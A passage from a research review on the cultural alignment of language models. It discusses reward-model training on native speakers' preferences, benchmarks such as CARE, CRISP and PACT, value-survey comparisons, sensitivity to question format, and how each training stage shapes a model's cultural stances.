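Training on native speakers' comparisons also helped Gemma2-9B more than two alternatives did. Its score across all question types in Chinese rose from 6.49 to 6.90. Training on larger sets of general comparisons instead lowered the score to between 6.13 and 6.38, and supervised fine-tuning on CARE's reference answers left it almost unchanged at 6.44.

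Guo and colleagues conclude that a model needs some basic knowledge of a culture before preference learning can help. For example, Mistral-7B's score on Chinese entities, such as foods and places, fell from 3.03 to 2.43 after training. Their conclusion seems to apply more to facts than to norms, since Llama3.1-8B started with low scores on norms in Chinese and Arabic and made the largest gains in their table.

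Zhao and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on the norms of nine countries, separately and together. Its answers to the World Values Survey moved closer to each country's. For Iraq, similarity rose from 70.8 to 86.4 out of 100 when the model was trained for that country alone. The training norms came from the same survey, so this mostly confirms that the training worked. The separately trained models also moved closer to all nine countries' published scores on a different values questionnaire, which is better evidence that some of what they learned applies beyond the survey.

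The survey measure doesn't fit the training goal very well, because it compares the distribution of a model's answers with that of a country's, while the reward favours the majority view. Suppose a country splits 60:40 on a two-answer question. With logarithms to base 2, a model that always gave the majority answer would score 76, and one that answered by tossing a coin would score 99.

### When the norm is already in writing

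Every verdict in CRISP depends on a norm that somebody had already written down. The result is still useful because it shows that comparisons can teach a norm to a reward model that is never given the norm's text. But it shows only that developers can teach stated norms this way. CRISP did not recover unstated norms from a community's feedback, because the community gave no feedback.

The difference matters most for exceptions. Suppose the list said that Valley guests refuse the first offer. GPT-5.6 Sol might excuse a guest who had been ill, since most people would, but it would have no basis for exempting brothers and sisters, who need not refuse at all. The reward model would learn to favor advice against accepting a sister's first offer, and a test graded using the same sentence would count that as correct. Spangher and colleagues' finding that stated criteria miss part of some communities'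 judgments suggests that such omissions are common, at least in fields like fiction.

Yuan and colleagues' quality checks were also likely to exclude local norms that few outsiders know. They kept a scenario only if GPT-5.5 could infer the norm from the culture and the clues in the text. When it failed, other copies of the model revised the scenario, and the team discarded it if it still failed after five rounds of checking. At least nine in ten scenarios passed, so either the sources contained few norms that were new to GPT-5.5 or the revisions added enough clues. A practice known only to people in the Valley would be new to GPT-5.5, and the revisions would not add enough clues for the model to infer it.

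CultureRL has a different problem, because its norms describe what most people in a country say they believe. In the divided Valley, most people privately dislike the refusal that their neighbours expect. A survey of their personal opinions would produce the statement "guests should feel free to accept the first offer", and the reward model would deduct a point from any answer that advised refusing. Some of CultureRL's statements, such as one that family is very important in a person's life, express broad values rather than norms.

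### Norms that locals know and web pages seldom explain

CARE offers a way to estimate which kinds of cultural knowledge are written down. Guo and colleagues asked native speakers whether they knew the answer to each question without looking it up. They also searched Google for each question and had a language model score the best of the top ten pages on a scale of 1 to 10. Each cell gives the figures for Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, in that order.

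| Type of question | Questions that locals could answer | Score of the best web page |
|---|---|---|
| Social norms | 96%, 100%, 87% | 2.69, 2.31, 2.63 |
| Everyday knowledge | 100%, 90%, 93% | 2.90, 2.96, 3.00 |
| Opinions | 53%, 90%, 87% | 4.53, 3.11, 2.77 |
| Entities | 50%, 70%, 17% | 5.63, 5.87, 3.43 |
| Literacy (proverbs, slang and so on) | 56%, 20%, 23% | 6.53, 7.19, 2.97 |

Locals knew almost all the answers about norms, yet web pages answered those questions worst. The reverse was true for proverbs and slang in Chinese and Arabic. One would expect this if people seldom explain norms that everyone around them follows. English searches also found better answers about norms and everyday knowledge than local-language searches did. Guo and colleagues suggest that foreigners are more likely to ask about such things and write them down. A visitor from the Coast is more likely than the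 aunt to post about second helpings, but won't know about the exception for brothers and sisters.

Language models can still know norms that are hard to find by searching. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, scored between 8.7 and 9.0 on the norm questions for all three cultures. A model can combine remarks from thousands of conversations, none of which would answer the question on its own. The questions also favour norms that someone has noticed. Native speakers who had studied abroad wrote new questions by looking through posts about culture shock, which cover only practices that surprised somebody enough to mention them.

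Native speakers can still supply what a written norm omits. If one of CARE's questions had been about a guest at her sister's table, a rater from the Valley could have given the advice to refuse a low score, even if she had never put the exception into words. But she could only have rated the answers she was shown. Almost all of them came from the same nine language models, and all nine might have advised refusing.

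### Held-out norms and the tests of recovery

The studies also differ in what they kept out of training, and so in which tests of recovery their results can speak to.

| Study | Source of the verdicts | What was new in testing | Test of recovery it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Language models with written references; people checked a sample | Existing reward models faced new items; Think-as-Locals trained on the cultures it was tested on | Matching, against written references |
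| Yuan and colleagues | A language model with the written norm in view | Norms, but no cultures | A limited new-case test, for written norms |
| Guo and colleagues | Native speakers; a language model graded the tests against human-written references | Questions from the same pool, plus two outside benchmarks | Matching |
| Zhao and colleagues | A language model with majority survey answers in view | Other questionnaires and tasks, but no countries | Matching, against national opinion |

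Yuan and colleagues come closest to the new-case test. They divided their data by norm, so all the scenarios based on a given norm went into either training or testing. CRISP's success on NormCompass therefore can't come from training on the same norm in another scenario, unless the sources contained that norm in different words. That is possible, because removing duplicates cut the list only from 1,636 norms to 1,629.

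It is unclear how a reward model could judge by a norm absent from its training, since knowing that German colleagues expect a present to be opened at once is little help with German table manners. Most likely, the underlying Qwen model had already been trained on text about many of these norms, and the comparisons taught it to use that knowledge when scoring. That would be valuable in a product, but it isn't learning a norm from feedback, and it would fail for a community missing from the training text. The new-case test also differs because it starts from a norm the system has already seen in use. Nobody in these studies asked members of a community to judge a systematic set of variations on one norm.

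None of the four teams tried to separate norms from habits. CARE has separate categories for social norms and everyday knowledge, but its raters used the same scale for both. A low rating could mean that an answer recommended something offensive or that it gave the wrong starting time for a film.

In CRISP, habits could turn into norms. One of its sources, CulturalBench, includes questions about what would be unusual in a culture. Yuan and colleagues used a language model to extract the norms, and told it to rewrite these questions as things to avoid. If a quiz about the Valley asked which drink would be unusual after dinner, and the correct answer was coffee, the list would gain a norm against asking for coffee.

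## How released language models compare with people's norms

Users see a finished model's answers rather than a reward model's scores. These answers combine the effects of pretraining, demonstrations, comparisons and the prompt. Researchers have compared them with people's views mainly by giving models situations where a local norm conflicts with a personal preference, and by asking models questions from international value surveys.

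### When a norm and a preference conflict

*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) introduces PACT, a benchmark in which an "actor" must either follow a norm or do what someone would prefer. The other person, the "receiver", comes from the country whose norm applies. For example, a guest at a meal in India can wait for the host to begin or start while the food is hot. The norms came from two existing collections, NormAd-ETI and CultureAtlas, and GPT-4o wrote a plausible preference to conflict with each one. Varying the actor's country and both people's age and gender expanded 6,640 scenarios to 318,720.

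Six models then chose between the norm and the preference. Five were open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the sixth was GPT-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. The table shows how often each model allowed the preference.

| Model | NormAd-ETI | CultureAtlas |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45% | 34% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-7B-Chat | 2% | 24% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 21% | 3% |
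| Qwen-3-4B | 8% | 13% |
| Mistral-7B | 1% | 1% |

The percentages are rough, since the paper elsewhere gives Llama a rate above 70 percent. But Llama was consistently the most permissive of the open models, and Mistral the least.

The prompt included the norm, so PACT measures how much weight a model gives to a norm, not whether the model had already learned it. A model trained on no text about the Valley could still do the task, because the prompt would include the fact that guests there refuse once.

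Most models allowed a departure from the norm most often when both people wanted it. In a follow-up, larger models allowed it an average of 1.9 percent of the time when only the actor wanted it, 8.7 percent when only the receiver did, and 26.2 percent when both did. This pattern is sensible, because if a Valley host and guest both find the ritual refusal tedious, and each knows it, the guest can say yes at once without offending anyone. Mistral followed the norm almost every time, even when both people wanted to depart from it.

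The paper reports a 7.8 percent shift due to country, compared with 1 percent for age and 0.7 percent for gender. Models were slightly more lenient with younger actors and with women. They let preferences override the norm more often in Western, English-speaking and Latin American settings, and applied the norm more often in Asia and the Middle East. They were stricter with actors from the receiver's own country than with foreigners.

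A stereotype that Westerners can do as they like and everyone else must conform may explain part of the regional pattern. But each country also had its own set of norms, and a scenario about covering one's hair in Afghanistan differs from one about tipping in the United States in more than the country's name. Borah and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of norms contributes to the country effects. To isolate the effect of the name, they would have to keep a norm fixed and change only the country.

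### Personal choices and perceived norms

Borah and colleagues also surveyed 200 people in five countries about 63 of the scenarios. Participants said what they would do as the actor and what most people in the situation would consider appropriate. The second answer measures what Bicchieri calls normative expectations, which most preference datasets leave out.

| Participants' country | Would follow the preference themselves | Thought the preference appropriate | Gap in points |
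|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42.1% | 30.0% | +12.1 |
| India | 23.9% | 18.6% | +5.3 |
| United Kingdom | 23.9% | 21.8% | +2.1 |
| United States | 22.9% | 26.8% | −3.9 |
| South Africa | 33.9% | 41.1% | −7.2 |

Brazilians allowed themselves more freedom than they thought others would grant them. Americans and South Africans allowed themselves less, perhaps because people often choose to be polite when nobody requires it.

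The gaps in some individual scenarios are larger than these averages. In a scenario set in Brazil, only 20 percent of Brazilian participants would accept a host's coffee if they wanted to avoid caffeine late in the day, but 80 percent said that accepting was the appropriate thing to do. Probably only about five people judged that scenario, but the reversal resembles the one in the divided Valley. A developer who asked people only what they would do themselves would train a chatbot to recommend declining the coffee.

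The norm judgments are less informative than they look, because participants read in the survey's instructions that one option followed "the local social or cultural expectation" and the other followed the actor's preference. Someone who knew nothing about the country could therefore work out the expected answer.

This may also help explain the surprising finding that participants agreed least about scenarios set in their own country. Borah and colleagues measured agreement as the share of people who chose the more common option, which was about 80 percent for participants' own countries, compared with about 90 percent for nearby countries and 88 percent for distant ones. Five people answering at random would average 69 percent. Borah and colleagues take the lower figure as evidence of real disagreement within cultures, and cite research showing that people see more variety in their own group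 than in others. That is plausible, since a Valley resident would want to know whether the guest was the host's sister, whereas an outsider would have little to go on except the label. A developer who judged raters by how often they agreed would then prefer the outsiders.

### What the correlation of 0.24 measures

The models answered the same two questions as the participants, but without the labels that participants had seen. When answering as themselves, the models allowed the preference in 32.6 percent of personal choices and only 15.3 percent of norm judgments. For people, the averages across the five countries in the table are 29 and 28 percent. The models therefore distinguished much more sharply than people did between what they would do and what was proper, and they treated the norms as more binding. In a scenario on an Argentine bus, 73 percent of people would have kept their seat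 for comfort rather than offer it, but none of the models chose to keep it.

Borah and colleagues also report that the best correlation between models and people was only 0.24. This figure doesn't compare the answers themselves. It compares how divided the answers were. If $h_i$ is the share of people who followed the norm in scenario $i$, and $m_i$ is the share of a model's answers that did, the two quantities are

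$$u_i = \max(h_i,\,1-h_i), \qquad v_i = \max(m_i,\,1-m_i)$$

To get varied answers from a model, the researchers had it answer each question as 20 personas with different backgrounds. They then correlated $u$ with $v$ across scenarios. If 90 percent of people followed a norm and 90 percent of the personas broke it, $u$ and $v$ would both be 0.9, which would count as perfect agreement.

GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.24, meaning its personas disagreed slightly more in scenarios that divided people. Few people judged each scenario, so the human figures are noisy and even an ideal model would have scored well below 1. Still, the result gives developers no reason to think that they can use model personas to find out which norms a community disputes.

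Personas also didn't reliably bring the models' overall rates of norm-following answers closer to people's. The average error in these rates fell from 28 to 22 percentage points for OLMo and from 19 to 15 for Qwen, but rose from 9 to 13 for DeepSeek.

### Comparisons with value surveys

Earlier comparisons looked at values and opinions rather than norms. Durmus and colleagues (2023) built the GlobalOpinionsQA dataset from 2,556 questions in cross-national surveys, and found that the answers of Anthropic's Claude most resembled those of people in Western countries. Tao and colleagues (2024) asked five of OpenAI's GPT models ten survey questions. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), all five gave answers close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country in the prompt moved the later models' answers closer to that country's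 in 71 to 81 percent of cases.

Studies of newer models have found both effects again. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) found that open models leaned Western by default and that naming a country partly reduced this lean, though not for every country.

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked four recent models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash) to estimate what share of people in each of 40 countries would give each answer to ten questions from the World Values Survey. They asked for these estimates rather than the models' own opinions, and repeated every question ten times. They used the estimates to place each country on the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions, then compared its position with the survey's. When the prompt named a country, the models generally placed it close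 to its most recent survey position. A year earlier, *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) had found that models' descriptions of different countries clustered near the middle of the scale. The two studies used different methods, so newer models may explain only part of the improvement.

The models did worse at tracking how values changed over time. Daryani and colleagues used survey results from about 1999 to 2023 and also named particular years in the prompt. The models tended to describe a country's values as they had been several years before the latest survey. They understated how far values had shifted, added change where there had been little, and rarely reproduced reversals in a country's trend. If the Valley's guests began to accept the first offer, a chatbot might keep recommending the ritual refusal for years.

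A model that accurately estimates a country's opinions also won't necessarily follow them when it gives advice. It might correctly estimate that most people there think children should obey their parents, and still tell a user from that country to follow her own wishes. The ten questions don't cover norms like those about second helpings, either.

Researchers disagree about where the Western default comes from. Tao and colleagues attributed it to training data. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) found the same default but attributed it to the test, a set of ten questions in English whose answers researchers reduce to two dimensions. It cited AceGPT-7B, a model with extra training on Arabic text that did not move towards Arab values, and three Chinese Qwen2.5 models that all leaned towards self-expression. These cases count against the idea that a model simply takes on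 the values of the main language of its training data, but they don't show that the questionnaire creates the default. Zhang and colleagues found a similar lean without a questionnaire, in 21 models' answers to everyday requests. All these models may have learned from similar English text, or from one another's answers.

### How the format of a question changes the result

Any such comparison assumes that a model would give much the same answers if the researcher presented the questions differently. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested this on five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using 180 questions from GlobalOpinionsQA. They changed only how they presented the questions. The options ran either from "very important" to "not at all important" or in reverse, and the model replied with either a number or the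 full wording.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation across the 15 countries in the data was 0.114. Reversing the options or changing the form of the reply often shifted a model's answers by more than that. The order of the options could therefore determine which country a model seemed to resemble.

The lack of a neutral option can have an even larger effect. In an earlier study, Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues also found unequal values when they offered four options without a midpoint, but when they added "no preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. Forcing a choice between two answers can thus produce a preference that a model wouldn't otherwise express, and it can do the same with a rater who thinks neither answer is better.

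PACT has the same weakness. In a check on option order, OLMo chose the norm-following answer as its personal choice 42 percent of the time when that answer came first and 88 percent when it came second. This 46-point difference is several times any country's average gap between personal choices and norm judgments in the human survey. The main benchmark shuffles the order, which protects its averages, but a model's answer to any one scenario can still depend on the order.

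Khan and colleagues also tried to make models answer as people from particular countries. With a standard prompt, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as one country's were from another's. An optimised prompt reduced this to 1.94 times. Some of this distance probably comes from comparing single answers with national averages. A model that must pick one of four options can score only 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, so it will be at least 0.12 away from a country that averages 0.55. Daryani and colleagues avoided this problem by asking models for the whole distribution of answers. They also cite work in which models gave distributions that correlated above 0.96 across differently worded prompts. Models may be more consistent when they describe a population than when they answer as one of its members.

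The earlier conclusions still hold, but less strongly. If a model's answers are slightly closer to one country's than to another's when measured with one format, that is poor evidence that the model favours either country. The finding that models default to Western norms is more credible because it has appeared with different models, different questions and free-text answers. Khan and colleagues say these evaluations are not fundamentally invalid, and recommend that researchers register their designs in advance and look for formats that would overturn their own results.

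In *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025) argue that better questionnaires won't be enough. They see cultural alignment as a property of a particular exchange rather than of a whole model, because the right answer depends on cultural cues in the user's message. This fits the example of the guest who doesn't mention where the dinner is, since no score for the model could show which advice she needs. It explains less about Khan and colleagues' results, because the order of the options isn't a cultural cue.

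### One answer, several possible causes

Suppose careful testing shows that a released chatbot advises guests to accept at once (A) in 88 percent of its answers and to refuse once (B) in the rest. It would be tempting to blame the raters for preferring the Coast's manners. But under the RLHF objective with $\beta = 1$, the final odds depend on two things:

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} \times e^{\,r(A)-r(B)}$$

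The first factor comes from the reference model, which pretraining and demonstrations have already shaped, and the second comes from the comparisons. Very different training histories can therefore produce the same chatbot.

| Reference model recommends A | Raters choose A over B | Released chatbot recommends A |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 50% | 88% |
| 50% | 88% | 88% |
| 98% | 12% | 88% |

In the last row, a large majority of the raters hold the Valley's view. Their comparisons moved the chatbot towards that view, but it started too far away for them to close the gap. The reference model's 98 percent could come from the pretraining text or from a few hundred demonstrations. A company may also add hidden instructions to every conversation, and a user who names the Valley may get different advice. Tests of the finished product can't separate these causes.

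### Before and after training

Comparing versions of one model from different stages of training gets closer to an answer. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, did this for nine models based on Llama 2 and Mistral. They used 245 questions from GlobalOpinionsQA to measure how much more a model's answers resembled American opinion than opinion in other countries. The base version of Llama 2 was 0.3 percent closer to American opinion than to Jordanian opinion, and the chat version was 4.5 percent closer. The same gap with China rose from 1.4 to 3.1 percent. The base model was 2.5 percent closer to Nigeria than to the United States, while the chat model was 3.5 percent closer to the United States. The other models shifted in similar ways, but the comparison with Germany and Australia hardly changed. Given what Khan and colleagues found,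 shifts of this size need checking with other question formats. Meta also never released the intermediate version of Llama 2 Chat, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of its shift came from training on demonstrations and how much from training on comparisons.

A second test separates the effect of supervised fine-tuning from that of preference tuning. Models read transcripts of a guessing game and had to name the secret word. The base models did about equally badly with American, Indian and Nigerian English. Supervised fine-tuning of one Mistral model then raised accuracy by 29.3 points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian and 15.2 for Indian. Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about 1 percent to as much as 17.1 percent, and preference tuning added little to it. Most of the gap therefore came from the demonstrations used in fine-tuning, although the test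 measures how well models understand a dialect, not whether they judge by a community's norms. Training also improved reading comprehension in most of the nine languages tested, so it didn't always favour English speakers.

Ryan and colleagues also examined the reward model behind Starling, one of the chatbots. They had it score different countries as answers to questions such as which country has the best flag. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with Americans' ranking of countries in a 2017 poll. But the chatbot trained with this reward model did not adopt the ranking and stayed close to its base model. Ryan and colleagues suggest that training included few questions of this kind, so the bias never affected the result. Even a reward model that had learned a culture's norms perfectly might have no effect if the training prompts never involved those norms. GPT-4 made the original comparisons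 for Starling and two of the other three chatbots, so most of this evidence concerns AI feedback rather than human feedback.

PACT's comparison of base models with their instruction-tuned versions covers norms directly, but the two versions in each pair differ by a whole programme of training. The tuned version of Llama was much more permissive of personal preferences than its base version, and Qwen's was slightly more so, while DeepSeek's and especially Mistral's adhered more to the norm. Borah and colleagues looked for explanations in the developers' descriptions of their training, and rightly call the results correlational. Some of the differences may also arise because base models are bad at answering in the required format. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) found that training a base Llama model on survey data sharply reduced its invalid answers but did not necessarily improve its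 understanding of cultural values.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ran the cleanest experiment, because they trained the models themselves and could change one part of the training at a time. They started from base versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 and tracked the stance of each model's answers to 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.

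Demonstrations had a fast and large effect. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an OpenAI model, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and that probability approached its peak within the first tenth of training. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, hardly changed neutrality but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15, so the choice of demonstrations caused the difference.

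Training on standard preference data usually changed models' stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues explain that the chosen and rejected answers in these datasets express nearly the same values, so comparing them gives little information about values. Zhang and colleagues found the same problem when the candidate answers came from a single model. In one exception, an optimisation method raised support for action on climate change by 0.27, more than Alpaca had changed views on immigration. When Bhatia and colleagues built artificial pairs whose answers clearly differed in values, preference training could change a model's stance, and different methods produced different stances from the same data.

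Bhatia and colleagues did not study pretraining, and the political stances they examined are not practice-embedded norms. But their results make it risky to attribute a released model's manners to its raters, who may never have seen a pair of answers in which those manners differed.
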